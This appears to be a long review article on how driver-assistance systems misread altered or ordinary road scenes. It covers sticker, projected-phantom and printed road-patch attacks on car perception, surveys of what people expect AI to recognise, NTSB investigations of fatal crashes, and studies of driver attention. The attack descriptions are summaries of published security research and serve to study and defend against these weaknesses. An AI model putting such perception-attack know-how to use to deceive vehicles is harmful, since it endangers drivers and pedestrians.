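An attack's success rate on a research model is a very poor guide to its success rate on a particular car. But the software in cars on sale can also misread a sign or road marking that a person reads correctly. It seems easier to make a car detect something that isn't there than to make it miss something real, at least for lane lines and probably for signs. A false stop sign can make a car stop in moving traffic, where the driver behind has no reason to expect it, while a missed one can send it through a junction.

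The researchers chose the place and altered the scene themselves, mostly on closed roads, so these tests don't measure how often such attacks happen. McAfee called its own work "highly academic", and in 2020 Nassi and colleagues knew of no phantom attack outside research.

The results also go out of date quickly for new cars, though they can still apply to used ones. By the time McAfee published, Mobileye's newer camera no longer seemed to misread the taped sign, but many older Teslas still had the vulnerable camera.

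Software updates can fix an ordinary security hole quickly. Tencent Keen Security Lab also steered a Tesla with a game controller, and Tesla said it had fixed the main vulnerability involved before the lab reported it. A learned model's response to stickers or phantoms is harder to fix, because no single faulty line of code causes it. The carmaker has to retrain the model or add another check, and then make sure the car still responds to real signs.

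New features can also create new weaknesses. Early in 2020, McAfee noted that the newest Teslas did not appear to read traffic signs, so a strip of tape on a speed limit sign could not have fooled them. Later that year, Nassi and colleagues reported that a Tesla with newer hardware, which could now respond to stop signs, had stopped for a phantom one.

Wang and colleagues tested four cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years, and the makers may have changed the software since. An owner of one of the five listed models cannot tell from the paper or from her own experience whether her model was the one that missed the stop signs. What she learned about the car before an update may also not hold after it.

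## What people expect a car to see when a sign has been altered

An altered stop sign is most dangerous when the car misreads it and the driver expects the car to read it correctly. A driver who distrusts the car can read the sign herself and brake. In three surveys, researchers asked people whether AI would recognise altered signs or road markings, and each time concluded that people expect too much of it. The surveys provide fairly good evidence that people judge what AI can recognise by what they can see themselves, but weaker evidence about how wrong this makes them.

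### One altered stop sign

Garcia, Mishler and colleagues (2022), in *Drivers' Understanding of Artificial Intelligence in Automated Driving Systems*, showed people pictures of an ordinary stop sign and of the same sign under a multicoloured transparent film generated with Eykholt and colleagues' method. They recruited 281 people, mostly students taking part for course credit, and analysed the answers of the 205 who finished the survey and passed two attention checks. Participants, who were not told that one picture was an attack, rated from 1 to 5 how far they agreed that each picture showed a stop sign and that "current AI technology" would classify it as one.

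| Average agreement (1 to 5) | Original sign | Altered sign |
|---|---|---|
| "I think this image shows a stop sign" | 4.96 | 4.92 |
| AI will classify it as a stop sign | 4.50 | 4.15 |

Participants expected the film to hinder the AI more than it hindered them. Their rating of the AI fell by 0.35 and their rating of themselves by only 0.04, a statistically significant difference. But the AI's average rating on the altered sign was 4.15 out of 5, which is still clear agreement. Individual ratings typically varied by about a point, so some participants must have been neutral or doubtful.

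People who trusted AI in driving more also rated it higher on the altered sign, but the correlation was weak (0.27), so trust accounted for only about 7 percent of the variation in ratings. People who said they understood AI well tended to trust it more, but their understanding was not significantly related to their ratings of it on that sign. Apparently, they did not learn from their general knowledge of AI that a coloured film might fool it.

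### Eleven kinds of sign

In *Human Perception of AI Capabilities at Classifying Perturbed Roadway Signs*, Garcia, Chen and colleagues (2025) extended the test to 11 kinds of sign, including yield, school zone and roundabout signs. They took two pictures of each and made four versions of every picture, for a total of 88 images. They made the faint version with projected gradient descent, a standard attack that changes an image in many small steps, each raising the model's loss. Participants rated every image twice on a seven-point scale, once for themselves and once for the AI. The table combines both ratings.

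| Version | What a person sees | Average rating (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | An ordinary sign | 6.16 |
| Faint attack | Almost the same picture | 6.16 |
| Visible attack | A readable sign with a pattern on it | 6.15 |
| Scrambled pixels | No recognisable sign | 2.54 |

The researchers recruited 230 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. They excluded 64, including 34 they suspected of using automated tools to fill in the survey, and analysed the remaining 166. Across all the images, participants rated themselves slightly above the AI, at 5.33 against 5.18. This gap did not differ significantly between the four versions (p = 0.341).

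Garcia and colleagues predicted that people would overestimate the AI most on the faint attack, but they did not find this. The faint attack is a poor test of what people know, though, because participants could hardly tell those images from the originals. Even an expert on adversarial examples would have had to rate them the same. The visible attack is more informative because participants could see the pattern. The researchers had generated that pattern to defeat a model, yet it lowered the average rating by only 0.01.

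### Judging the car by one's own eyes

The simplest explanation is projection, meaning that participants judged whether the AI could read a sign by whether they could read it themselves. This would produce the pattern in the table, with high ratings for the three versions that people can read and low ratings for the scrambled one. The same pattern would also be expected if participants generalised from a car's ordinary driving to scenes that look similar to them.

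In the 2022 survey, Garcia and colleagues suggested a different cause, the perfect automation schema. This explanation fits less well because participants in both surveys rated the AI below themselves, and people who expected near-perfect performance might have thought that software could recover something from scrambled pixels.

The 2022 result also suggests that projection has limits, since those participants gave the AI a lower rating for the film. They judged only two pictures, so the contrast was hard to miss. Participants in the 2025 survey rated 88 pictures twice, in random order, which took 55 minutes on average. Garcia and colleagues acknowledge that the participants may have become tired or bored. Someone who thinks carefully about one altered sign may therefore start from her own reading of it and lower her estimate for the machine a little.

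The wording of the questions could have produced some of the pattern too. Each statement named the sign that was really in the picture, so participants who recognised it could agree without having any view about how machines see. Asking what the AI would report, with "speed limit 45" as one of the answers, would have revealed more about what people expect.

Participants gave the AI higher ratings on signs that they considered more critical to safety, except when the pixels were scrambled. Garcia and colleagues suggest that people may expect a car to concentrate on important signs, as a careful driver would. However, participants also rated themselves higher on those signs, and the trend did not differ significantly between the two sets of ratings. They may have known the important signs better. Some people also tick high numbers on every question, which would produce the same link between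 importance and ratings.

Garcia and colleagues point out that vision software gives a stop sign no special weight for being important. Even so, a car could recognize stop signs better than roundabout signs if its training images contained more stop signs. People who expect better performance on stop signs because of their importance would then be right, but for the wrong reason.

### Dirt, ice and a missed stop

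Zhang, Chen and Xiong (2023), in *Human Drivers’ Situation Awareness of Autonomous Driving Under Physical-world Attacks*, compared an altered stop sign with an altered road. The road had a patch printed with marks that look like dirt. Sato, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Dirty Road Can Attack*, had designed the patch to make lane-centring software steer a car out of its lane. The study recruited 100 American car owners online, about nine in ten of whom had never driven an automated car. They rated how well they and the AI would recognise the sign or the lane lines, and how safely a person and the AI would drive there.

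Ratings fell for both altered scenes, but the AI's average ratings stayed above the midpoint of the seven-point scale. Participants thought the AI would recognise the altered stop sign less well than they did themselves, but they made no such distinction for the lane lines on the dirty road.

Each participant then watched an 11-second video of a simulated car encountering one of the attacks. In the road video, the car swerved left and hit an oncoming truck. Of the 43 people who saw it, 28 wrote that the AI had malfunctioned or been confused, and 24 mentioned the state of the road. Several thought the patch was ice or water.

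Ice is a sensible guess, because drivers have encountered icy roads and have almost certainly never seen a patch printed to fool a car. For safety, whether a driver expects the car to fail matters more than whether she can name the cause. A driver who sees what looks like ice ahead has a good reason to take over, even if it is really a printed patch. But participants gave this explanation after watching the crash, so it doesn't show what they would have thought as the car approached the patch.

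In the stop-sign video, the car failed to recognise the sign and overshot it. Even so, 54 of the 57 people who saw it wrote that the car or the AI had stopped at the sign. Thirteen wrote that the AI had not stopped or that a human had stepped in, and one answer could count under both headings. Only three explicitly said that something about the sign was malicious.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that people overlooked the violation because human drivers overshoot stop signs so often. They add that the sign's size and angle in the video may have made the alteration hard to see. No group watched a car handle an unaltered sign, so the study can't distinguish these explanations from ordinary inattention to a short clip.

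If drivers make the same mistake on the road and remember a failure as a success, they will have no reason to trust the car less. In the survey, people who had seen the collision came to trust AI in driving less than people who had seen the missed stop, although the software had failed in both videos.

After the road video, 34 of the 43 participants wanted the car to give some kind of alert. One wanted the AI to notify the driver that "it cannot identify what it sees". Such an alert would work only if the software could detect when it had failed to identify something. The model in Eykholt and colleagues' experiment gave the wrong label a much higher score than the right one, so a warning that depended on low scores might never have appeared. Participants may have assumed that the car, like a person, would usually know when it couldn't read a sign.

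Other participants asked for a simpler display. After the stop-sign video, 20 of the 57 wanted the car to point out the stop sign. One explained that a message such as "stop sign approaching" would show people that the AI had detected the sign. This display doesn't require the software to detect its own mistake, because a driver who sees a stop sign but no message can conclude that the car may have missed the sign.

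### How wrong the ratings are

In both of their surveys, Garcia and colleagues say the high ratings are overestimates because current AI has a 0 percent chance of classifying the attacked images correctly. That figure comes from the papers that proposed the attacks. Neither survey reports testing a model on the pictures participants saw.

The visible sticker attack comes from Eykholt and colleagues' work on a small research classifier. The same stickers had little effect on the standard detectors that Lu and colleagues tried. Nearly all the attacks failed when Wang, Xie and colleagues tested four production cars, in what UC Irvine (2025) describes as the first large-scale evaluation of its kind.

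Garcia and colleagues (2025) left "current AI technology" undefined to avoid biasing participants, so the statement has no single correct answer. If a participant was thinking of a recent production car, her high rating of the AI on a visibly altered sign may have been more accurate than a rating of zero. The faint attack is even less relevant to the road, where a camera would lose much of the pattern.

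A model's error may also leave the car's driving unchanged. Ma and colleagues ran a complete simulated car past fake stop signs and counted how often it stopped. Their own patterns stopped it every time, while the earlier attacks they tested never did, mainly because the car recognised those signs only at short range. They had an interest in this result, but it still shows that an attack can often fool a model without affecting where the car stops. *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System* (2025) similarly criticises most attack studies for leaving out the safety mechanisms cars already have.

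The evidence that people overestimate the AI is stronger for the dirty road. Sato and colleagues tested their patches on OpenPilot, open-source driver-assistance software that people use in real cars. In 80 scenarios from recorded drives, at least 97.5 percent of the attacks succeeded. But the researchers had full knowledge of the software, and patches made for one version of its lane-detection model worked on other versions only 63 percent of the time on average. In the real-car test, they fed the car recorded effects of the attack instead of driving it over a printed patch. These results are good evidence that the attack works on OpenPilot, but weak evidence that it would work on other cars.

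People can also be right on average and still unable to tell which sign a car will fail to read. The one production car that the attacks fooled still detected most of the altered stop signs it was tested on, but a driver who judged it by her own eyesight would have expected it to read them all. In Lee and See's terms, her trust would have poor resolution. The surveys support this conclusion better than they support the claim that people hugely overestimate the AI.

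People may be more mistaken about ordinary signs than altered ones. Participants in the 2022 survey gave AI 4.50 out of 5 for recognising a clean stop sign, but two of the four production cars did not recognise stop signs at all. A driver who expected either car to recognise one would have been wrong whether or not the sign had stickers.

Researchers can avoid the benchmark problem by setting the machine's accuracy themselves, so that they can compare a participant's trust with a known level of performance. Chen and Liu (2025), in *Impact of Road Event Recognition Reliability in Autonomous Vehicles on Driver Trust*, put 60 people in a simulator that recognized road events with 93, 80 or 60 percent reliability.

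### What people would do

A high rating need not mean that a driver would leave a sign to the car. If *p* is the chance that the car misses the sign, she does better to take over whenever

*p* × (cost of a missed sign) > cost of an unnecessary takeover.

If missing a stop sign is 1,000 times as bad as braking for it unnecessarily, a driver should take over once she thinks the car's chance of missing it is above one in a thousand. She could therefore strongly agree that the car will recognise the sign and still brake for it herself. *Position* (2025), a paper on attacks where a person makes the final decision, similarly argues that the harm depends both on whether the model errs and on how people evaluate and respond to its output.

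*Runtime Stealthy Perception Attacks against DNN-based Adaptive Cruise Control Systems* (2023) describes a small study in which 30 people sat in the driver's seat of a parked car equipped with OpenPilot and said whether they would take over. When shown a picture of a visible adversarial patch, 80 percent said they would. The rate fell as the researchers made their own patches harder to see.

This is consistent with the surveys, since someone can think the car will probably cope and still prefer to drive. But sitting in a parked car and judging patches probably made people more suspicious than an ordinary commute would, and nobody had to put down a phone or interrupt a conversation to take over. The researchers were also promoting a less visible attack, so the result suited their argument.

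Some alterations would give even a cautious driver little warning. For *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR* (2021), researchers reshaped a traffic cone to fool both cameras and LiDAR. They showed it online to experienced drivers, alongside a normal cone and two broken ones. The drivers generally found the altered cone no more suspicious than the normal one, and less suspicious than some of the broken ones.

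Sato and colleagues found that the dirty-road patch made the car leave its lane in less than 0.903 seconds on average, while they put a driver's average reaction time at 2.5 seconds. Even an attentive driver who waited for the car to swerve would usually be too late. She would have to take over when she saw the patch, but most of the people the researchers asked did not see it as a problem.

The researchers suggest that the public doesn't know such patches can be dangerous. Telling people might not help much. Stains and repairs are so common on roads that a driver who took over at every one would do so constantly, and almost never because of an attack. Drivers can reasonably ignore these marks, so carmakers can't rely on them to defend against this attack.

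Researchers have begun to record takeovers in simulators. In *Enhance Human Driver Situation Awareness of Adversarial Attacks in Automated Driving Systems*, Li, Gao and colleagues exposed drivers using Level 3 automation to different adversarial attacks and gave some drivers explanations from the system. Their preliminary results suggest that the explanations improved drivers' awareness of the situation more for some attacks than for others.

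Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *From Awareness to Intent*, studied failures in which a Level 2 car misses a hazard and gives no alarm. Nobody had altered the scenes, which included a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked car. The 48 drivers saw one of four displays projected onto the view ahead:

- nothing extra
- boxes around the objects the car had detected
- the car's planned path
- both the boxes and the path

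When the car missed a hazard, its box could be missing or the planned path could run straight through it.

The boxes improved drivers' awareness the most, and the planned path increased their trust the most. In the analysis, the displays also appeared to improve takeovers by improving awareness. This supports the participant who wanted a "stop sign approaching" message, since drivers who can see what the car has detected don't have to guess it from what they can see themselves. However, only about 12 people used each display, and every driver met six failures in one session. Someone who has just watched the car miss several hazards will look for a missing box much more carefully than an owner whose car has not failed in a year.

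## What crash investigators found about drivers' reliance

Unlike the staged tests, crash investigations cover fatal crashes in ordinary traffic in which drivers had relied on the car. The most detailed come from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent US agency that determines the probable cause of transport accidents and recommends changes. It does not regulate carmakers or decide who is legally to blame.

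### Lorries across the road

On the afternoon of 7 May 2016, a Tesla Model S on Autopilot was travelling at 74 mph near Williston, Florida, when an oncoming lorry turned left across its path. The car went under the trailer, which tore off its roof, and the driver died. The weather was clear and the sun was high behind the car. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017), the two drivers could have had up to 10.4 seconds to see each other, but neither the car nor its driver braked or steered.

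The car's records give no sign that its software detected the lorry. According to the NTSB, Tesla had not designed the system to identify crossing traffic, and its emergency braking was meant for vehicles ahead in the same lane. Ullrich and colleagues instead blamed the trailer's white colour against the sky. Investigators could not check whether colour also played a part because they recovered no camera images of the crash.

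Autopilot was on for 37 minutes of the 41-minute trip and detected the driver's hands on the wheel for only 25 seconds of that time. It displayed "Hold Steering Wheel" seven times and followed with a chime six times, but never reached the second, louder chime. The driver's last recorded action was to set the cruising speed to 74 mph, almost two minutes before the crash.

The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the lorry driver's failure to yield, combined with the car driver's inattention "due to overreliance on vehicle automation". It found that Autopilot's design had contributed by letting him disengage from driving for long periods and use the system in ways that went against warnings in the owner's manual. According to the manual, Autosteer, the steering part of Autopilot, was for motorways and similar roads without junctions. In September 2016 Tesla changed the software to warn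 drivers sooner and switch Autosteer off after three warnings, but drivers could still use it on any road with adequate lane markings.

Nearly three years later, a very similar crash happened in Delray Beach, Florida. Shortly before dawn on 1 March 2019, a Tesla Model 3 travelling at 69 mph hit a lorry crossing the highway from a farm driveway, and the car's driver died. NTSB's *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer* reports Tesla's explanation that the camera software did not consistently track the lorry and that the camera and radar detections never matched. Emergency braking required a match, and Tesla said it had not designed the braking for crossing traffic anyway.

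This driver had switched on cruise control 12.3 seconds before the crash and Autosteer 2.4 seconds after that. The car detected no hands on the wheel for the last 7.7 seconds, but at that speed it would not have shown a warning until about 25 seconds had passed. He drove this route to work every day. His wife had ridden with him while he used Autopilot and described him as vigilant.

He also had much less time to react than the driver in Williston. A security camera recorded another car passing in front of the lorry about four seconds before the crash, and the lorry began to cross only after that. By then the Tesla was at most about 123 metres away. A driver who took 1.5 seconds to react and braked at 7 metres per second squared would have needed about 114 metres to stop. This estimate fits the NTSB's conclusion that an attentive driver would have seen the lorry in time to take evasive action.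 But a driver who looked away for two of those four seconds could not have stopped in time.

The NTSB again found that the lorry driver had failed to yield and that the car driver was inattentive because of overreliance on Autopilot. It also criticised Tesla for not limiting Autopilot to the roads it was designed for. Tesla had rejected such limits during another investigation, saying they do not apply to Level 2 systems "because the driver determines the acceptable operating environment". It said Autopilot was safe on divided and undivided roads as long as the driver stayed attentive.

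Tesla's answer fits how SAE International divides duties at Level 2, but it requires the driver to know the car's limits. The five miles of highway around the Delray Beach crash had 34 side roads and driveways. A commuter could pass them every day without learning that the car might not respond to a crossing lorry, because on most days no lorry would pull out in front of him.

### A driver who knew about the fault

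NTSB's *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation* (2020) describes a crash on the morning of 23 March 2018. A Tesla Model X on Autopilot was approaching a motorway exit in Mountain View, California, where the painted lines were worn. Autopilot steered left, out of the lane and into the paved wedge between the motorway and the exit. With no car ahead any more, the Tesla accelerated towards its set speed of 75 mph. It hit the end of a concrete barrier at about 71 mph, and the driver died.

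The car gave no collision warning and detected no hands on the wheel in the last six seconds before the crash. The NTSB found that Autopilot steered into the wedge because of its limitations. It attributed the driver's failure to respond to overreliance on Autopilot and to distraction, probably by a game on his phone, and said that Tesla's ineffective monitoring of drivers contributed. Shortly after the crash, Tesla said that the driver had about five seconds and an unobstructed view of the barrier.

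He had complained to his family that Autopilot had veered towards this same barrier before, and the car's records showed him steering back on earlier trips. Better information about the system would probably not have helped him, because he already knew about the fault and where it occurred. This is one of the clearest cases for keeping trust separate from reliance, since he may well have distrusted the car at that spot and still not been watching when he reached it.

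### A pedestrian whose path kept disappearing

Five days earlier, on the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car had killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The car was a Volvo fitted with Uber's experimental driving system, and Uber paid an operator to sit at the wheel, watch the road and take over if necessary.

Unlike the Teslas in Florida, this car detected the hazard early, 5.6 seconds before impact. According to the NTSB's 2019 report on the crash, this did not help because Uber's tracking software treated an object as new whenever it changed the object's label, and ignored the object's earlier positions. Without those positions, the software could not calculate a speed or direction, so it predicted that the object would stay where it was.

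| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 to 2.7 | Vehicle and other, alternating | Along the next lane, or standing still after each change |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
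| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's lane |

The woman was walking across the road throughout. At a normal walking pace of 1.4 metres per second, she would have moved almost six metres sideways between when the system first detected her and when it labelled her "unknown". Software that kept her positions regardless of the labels could have drawn a line through them and found that it crossed the car's path.

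The labels also caused errors when they stayed the same. The software predicted that vehicles and bicycles would travel along a lane, so once it had briefly tracked her under one of those labels, it predicted that she would too. It never labelled her a pedestrian, and Uber had not designed it to account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk.

The system identified an imminent collision 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to wait one second before taking any emergency action, so that false alarms wouldn't make the car brake hard. Uber had also arranged for Volvo's own emergency braking to be off whenever Uber's system was driving. The car had barely begun to slow when it hit her at about 39 mph.

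The operator had been watching a television programme on her phone and looked up about a second before impact. She took hold of the wheel just before the car hit the woman, and braked just after. The NTSB said the probable cause was her failure to monitor the road because of the phone. The contributing factors it listed were Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and lack of measures against complacency, as well as the pedestrian's crossing and the state's insufficient oversight. Uber suspended testing on public roads and later changed the software so that it kept an object's earlier positions when it relabelled the object.

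This operator knew that her car was experimental and that her job was to watch it, so a mistaken belief about its ability is a less likely explanation for her behaviour than for an owner's, since an owner may believe that a car on sale is a finished product. Her case better fits the NTSB's general observation that people do badly at tasks "requiring passive vigilance".

### Two hands-free Fords

Ford's BlueCruise is a Level 2 system that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on certain mapped motorways, while a camera on the steering column checks where they are looking. NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) describes two crashes that happened with BlueCruise on. The camera provided evidence of where the drivers were looking, which the NTSB had lacked in Florida.

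On the night of 24 February 2024, a Ford Mustang Mach-E travelling at about 75 mph hit a Honda stopped in the centre lane of a motorway in San Antonio, Texas. The Honda's driver died. His blood alcohol was about four times the legal limit, which may be why he had stopped. The road was lit, and the Honda was visible for 1,300 feet, or about 12 seconds at the Ford's speed.

In the last five seconds before the crash, the Ford's driver looked mainly at the centre screen, where he was following directions to a charging station. He glanced at the road three times, for no more than 0.4 seconds in total. He later told Ford that he had definitely been paying attention to the road.

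The monitoring software also classed him as attentive. It had sounded alerts 29 and 8 seconds before the crash, but it counted a driver as distracted only after he had looked away for five seconds in a row, and a 0.2-second glance at the road restarted the count. A driver could look away for 4.9 seconds, glance up for 0.2 seconds and keep repeating this without an alert. He would see the road about 4 percent of the time and, at 75 mph, travel about 160 metres between glances.

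Eight days later, another Mach-E hit a stationary car at 72 mph in a 45 mph work zone in Philadelphia. The stationary car's driver had stopped in the left lane to help the driver of a disabled car, and the crash killed them both. The monitoring software recorded that the Ford's driver had looked at the road throughout the last five seconds before the crash. But an image from two seconds before the crash shows her holding a dark object near the top of the steering wheel. The NTSB thought she was probably using her phone, and found that the software could not distinguish a driver looking at the road from one looking at a phone held in line with the road.

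The car's records show that its sensors gave little warning. Two seconds before impact, the combined camera and radar data showed a moving vehicle 71 metres ahead and well to the right, presumably in another lane. They then showed no vehicle until 0.4 seconds before impact, when a stationary one appeared 15 metres ahead. That detection had a confidence score of 0 on a scale of 0 to 5, and emergency braking required a 5. In San Antonio, the same module saved no data, perhaps because the crash cut its power, so nobody knows whether that car's sensors detected the Honda.

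Ford deliberately designed its adaptive cruise control not to slow down, above 65 mph, for a vehicle its sensors had never detected moving. Ford said the sensors can mistake a sign or a bridge for a stopped car at long range, and braking unnecessarily endangers the traffic behind. The owner's manual did not mention this limit. Emergency braking had no such cut-off, but Ford told investigators that it would not expect current systems to detect a stationary vehicle with enough certainty to brake in conditions like these.

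The NTSB included overreliance in the probable cause of both crashes. In San Antonio, it found that the driver failed to respond because of distraction "stemming from overreliance" on the hands-free system, and that the system's inability to detect the Honda contributed. In Philadelphia, the NTSB named alcohol first, possibly made worse by cannabis, and then distraction stemming from overreliance and misuse. It also faulted Ford for letting the car go so far above the speed limit. Newsday reported that the Philadelphia driver faced a charge of homicide while driving under the influence.

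In *NTSB says ‘automation overreliance’ contributed to fatal SUV crashes in 2024*, Skores quotes Ford's response that the investigation had found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise". This is compatible with the NTSB's findings, because the NTSB criticised the system's design, not a broken part. Ford had deliberately designed the cruise control not to respond to stationary cars at high speed. But a driver who expects the car to brake faces the same danger as if a part had failed.

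### The car in Katy

In June 2026, a Tesla Model 3 left a residential street in Katy, Texas, at more than 70 mph, broke through the wall of a house and killed a 76-year-old woman inside. The driver told police that the self-driving software was on, and local authorities initially reported that the car's automated driving assistance was engaged.

The NTSB's preliminary report, published in July, found that the driver had overridden the software by pressing the accelerator all the way down, according to the Associated Press's *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash* (2026). Tesla's head of AI had already said this publicly in June, adding that the accelerator was still down after the crash.

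It is still unknown why he pressed it. According to Engadget's *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash* (2026), he said he had switched on the software while changing the music and then "passed out". The car recorded no braking in the final minutes. Prosecutors charged him with manslaughter in July, and the woman's family has sued him and Tesla. The NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause.

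He may have believed his first statement. A driver who has switched a system on and never switched it off may think it is driving, even while his own foot controls the speed. Bystanders and police cannot see which of them is in control either. A count of crashes based on first reports would have included this one as a failure of self-driving software, although the car's records suggest it was not.

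If he lost consciousness, over-trust explains little about the crash. It could help explain why he felt free to attend to the music beforehand, but the published evidence doesn't show whether it did.

### How investigators infer reliance

The NTSB infers overreliance in roughly this way:

1. The hazard was visible for long enough that an attentive driver could have responded.
2. The driver did not brake or steer.
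3. Investigators found no sign of another cause, such as fatigue, drink or a mechanical fault.
4. The driver had left the car to itself earlier in the trip, or had used the system where its maker said not to.

The argument for overreliance is strongest in the Williston crash, where the driver was sober and rested, had more than ten seconds to react, and had left the steering to the car for most of 37 minutes. Even there, the NTSB said it could not determine the reason for his inattention, although it attributed the inattention to overreliance in its statement of probable cause. It also wrote that he either did not know of the manual's warnings or did not heed them. He may have over-trusted the car if he did not know its limits, but if he ignored them, he may simply have been willing to take risks. He had received eight speeding tickets in about five years, which makes the second possibility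 harder to dismiss.

Step 4 is weakest for the Delray Beach crash, because Autopilot had been steering for less than ten seconds, and few people would call 7.7 seconds without a hand on the wheel a pattern. Step 3 fails for the Philadelphia crash, because alcohol alone could explain the driver's lack of response.

A driver's hands are also poor evidence of attention. Tesla's sensor measured torque, the turning force on the wheel, and the weight of a resting hand was enough to register. A driver could pass the check while reading a message or fail it while watching the road. Eye tracking is more direct, but the Philadelphia driver's gaze pointed in the right direction while she was probably looking at a phone. In San Antonio, the software's summary was wrong, but the more detailed underlying gaze record showed what the driver had been doing.

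The San Antonio record supports a fairly strong inference that BlueCruise removed a cue that normally limits how long drivers look away from the road. People look at navigation screens in ordinary cars too, but a driver steering by hand at 75 mph who saw the road for only 0.4 seconds out of five would probably have drifted out of the lane. The drift, or the fear of it, would have made him look up. BlueCruise prevented the drift by keeping the car centred. This effect could occur whatever the driver believed about the car's ability to detect a stopped Honda.

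These crashes differ from those on the Swedish test track, where drivers watched the obstacle and waited for the car to act. In Mountain View, Tempe and San Antonio, and probably in Philadelphia, the person at the wheel was looking at a screen. A driver who isn't looking may have misjudged the chance that something will need his attention in the next few seconds, but not how the car will handle a particular obstacle. This fits the rare-failure account better than the idea that drivers credit the car with humanlike sight, though none of the reports tested either explanation.

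Investigators also depend on the makers for much of this evidence. Only Tesla could retrieve and interpret the data from the Williston car, and Ford's technicians decrypted the BlueCruise records. Nothing suggests that either company altered the data, some of which embarrassed them. But US rules did not require cars to record what their driver-assistance systems were doing, so the data available after a crash depends largely on what the maker chose to save.

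### Whether any of them was an attack

The NTSB attributed none of these seven crashes to deliberate manipulation of a car's perception. The software failed to respond to crossing lorries, a pedestrian and stationary cars, and it followed worn road markings. In the Katy crash, the preliminary findings point to the accelerator. The Mountain View crash most resembles an attack test, because Tencent Keen Security Lab's stickers also led a Tesla out of its lane. However, traffic and weather alone can wear away road paint.

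Investigators would probably notice stickers on a sign or a printed patch on the road, since these would still be there when the police arrived. They would probably miss a projected image, which would be gone by then and might not appear in the car's records. The Ford in Philadelphia saved only one small picture per second, and Nassi and colleagues needed less than half a second to fool a Tesla with a phantom. Still, each of these crashes has an adequate explanation without an attacker.

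The seven cases show that a car can miss something a person would see even when nobody has altered the scene. Sticker attacks therefore do little to explain the deaths in these cases, although drivers may be equally unprepared for both kinds of failure. Seven cases cannot rule out that an attack has caused a crash elsewhere.

### What a case cannot show

A case report can show that something happened and how, but not how often it happens. The NTSB pointed this out in 2017, when it asked NHTSA to make carmakers report the miles people drive with automation switched on. Three fatal crashes in 100 million miles driven with a system is ten times the rate of three in a billion, but the crash reports would be the same in both cases.

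The number of crashes is also uncertain. Ford reported 35 incidents involving Level 2 systems to NHTSA between July 2021 and December 2025, three of them fatal. It learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later, from the driver's post on an owners' forum. It learned of the Philadelphia crash, which killed two people and closed a motorway for seven hours, only when the NTSB called a month later. Ford may therefore never hear of many smaller crashes, and the NTSB concluded that NHTSA's data are probably incomplete.

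The cases were also selected because they ended in crashes. Investigators examined the Williston driver's 37 minutes on Autopilot because he died at the end of them, and found that his hands were on the wheel for about 1 percent of that time. If few owners drove like that, his behaviour may have been unusually dangerous, but if most did, it would explain little about why he crashed when others did not. Researchers need to observe drivers on trips where nothing goes wrong to find out how common this behaviour is.

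## How owners use driver assistance on the road

Researchers have studied ordinary driving by fitting cars with cameras that film the driver and the road for weeks or months. *MIT Advanced Vehicle Technology Study* (2017) describes a large project of this kind. Earlier projects had mostly analysed the moments around crashes and near-crashes, but the MIT researchers also wanted to know how people use automation day to day.

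### Tesla drivers who looked away and still responded

Two analyses of Tesla drivers by MIT researchers seem to contradict each other. *Human Side of Tesla Autopilot* (Fridman et al., 2019) reported that drivers stayed "functionally vigilant" with Autopilot on. *A model for naturalistic glance behavior around Tesla Autopilot disengagements* (Morando et al., 2021) found that drivers looked away from the road for longer.

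Fridman and colleagues studied 18,928 Autopilot disengagements and identified a "tricky situation", one that could in theory have led to a crash, in 8,729 of them. Several people judged each situation until they agreed on whether the driver had responded in time, and concluded that the driver always had. According to Slashdot's *MIT Study*, a reader's summary of the paper, drivers acted before the problem developed in 90.6 percent of cases and responded promptly in another 4.5 percent. The remaining 4.9 percent were "other".

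Morando and colleagues analysed 290 occasions on which a driver switched Autopilot off on the motorway, none of them critical. *How Do Drivers Self-Regulate their Secondary Task Engagements?* (2022) reports their finding that the average glance away from the road was 0.3 seconds longer with Autopilot than in manual driving, and that the share of glances longer than two seconds was 425 percent higher. At 70 mph, a car covers about 63 metres in two seconds.

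Both findings can be true because Morando and colleagues measured where drivers looked, while Fridman and colleagues measured whether they responded in time. A driver can look down for longer on an empty stretch and look up again before a busy exit. CleanTechnica's *MIT Study on Tesla Autopilot Users Highlights Eye Patterns* (2021) cautions that longer glances don't necessarily mean inattention. In a Tesla Model 3, the speed and Autopilot's messages appear only on the central screen, so some glances at it are part of driving. But drivers can't time their glances around a hazard that appears suddenly, like the lorry in Delray Beach.

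Fridman and colleagues also looked only at moments when Autopilot disengaged. If a driver missed a hazard and the car or another motorist dealt with it, Autopilot probably stayed on, so they would not have counted the lapse.

The data contain no crashes, but they cover too few miles to give a good estimate of how often rare failures happen. The drivers travelled 323,384 miles, about 112,500 of them (34.8 percent) on Autopilot. Even with no late responses in that distance, the true rate of late responses could plausibly be as high as one per 37,500 Autopilot miles. At that rate, a driver who covers 10,000 Autopilot miles a year would respond too late about once every four years, and a million such drivers would do so about 270,000 times a year.

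The drivers may also have been unusually careful. The Drive's *MIT Study Showing High “Functional Vigilance” Among Autopilot Users* points out that the MIT team recruited some Tesla owners through online forums, where fans of the company would have had a reason to make Autopilot look safe. Others borrowed MIT's cars after checks on criminal and driving records, and received more training than ordinary buyers. The writer admits that his poor relations with Fridman coloured his view, but his point about recruitment doesn't depend on that. A Slashdot commenter who claimed to be one of the drivers reported thinking of the cameras only about 1 percent of the time, which is weak evidence that not everyone was performing for them.

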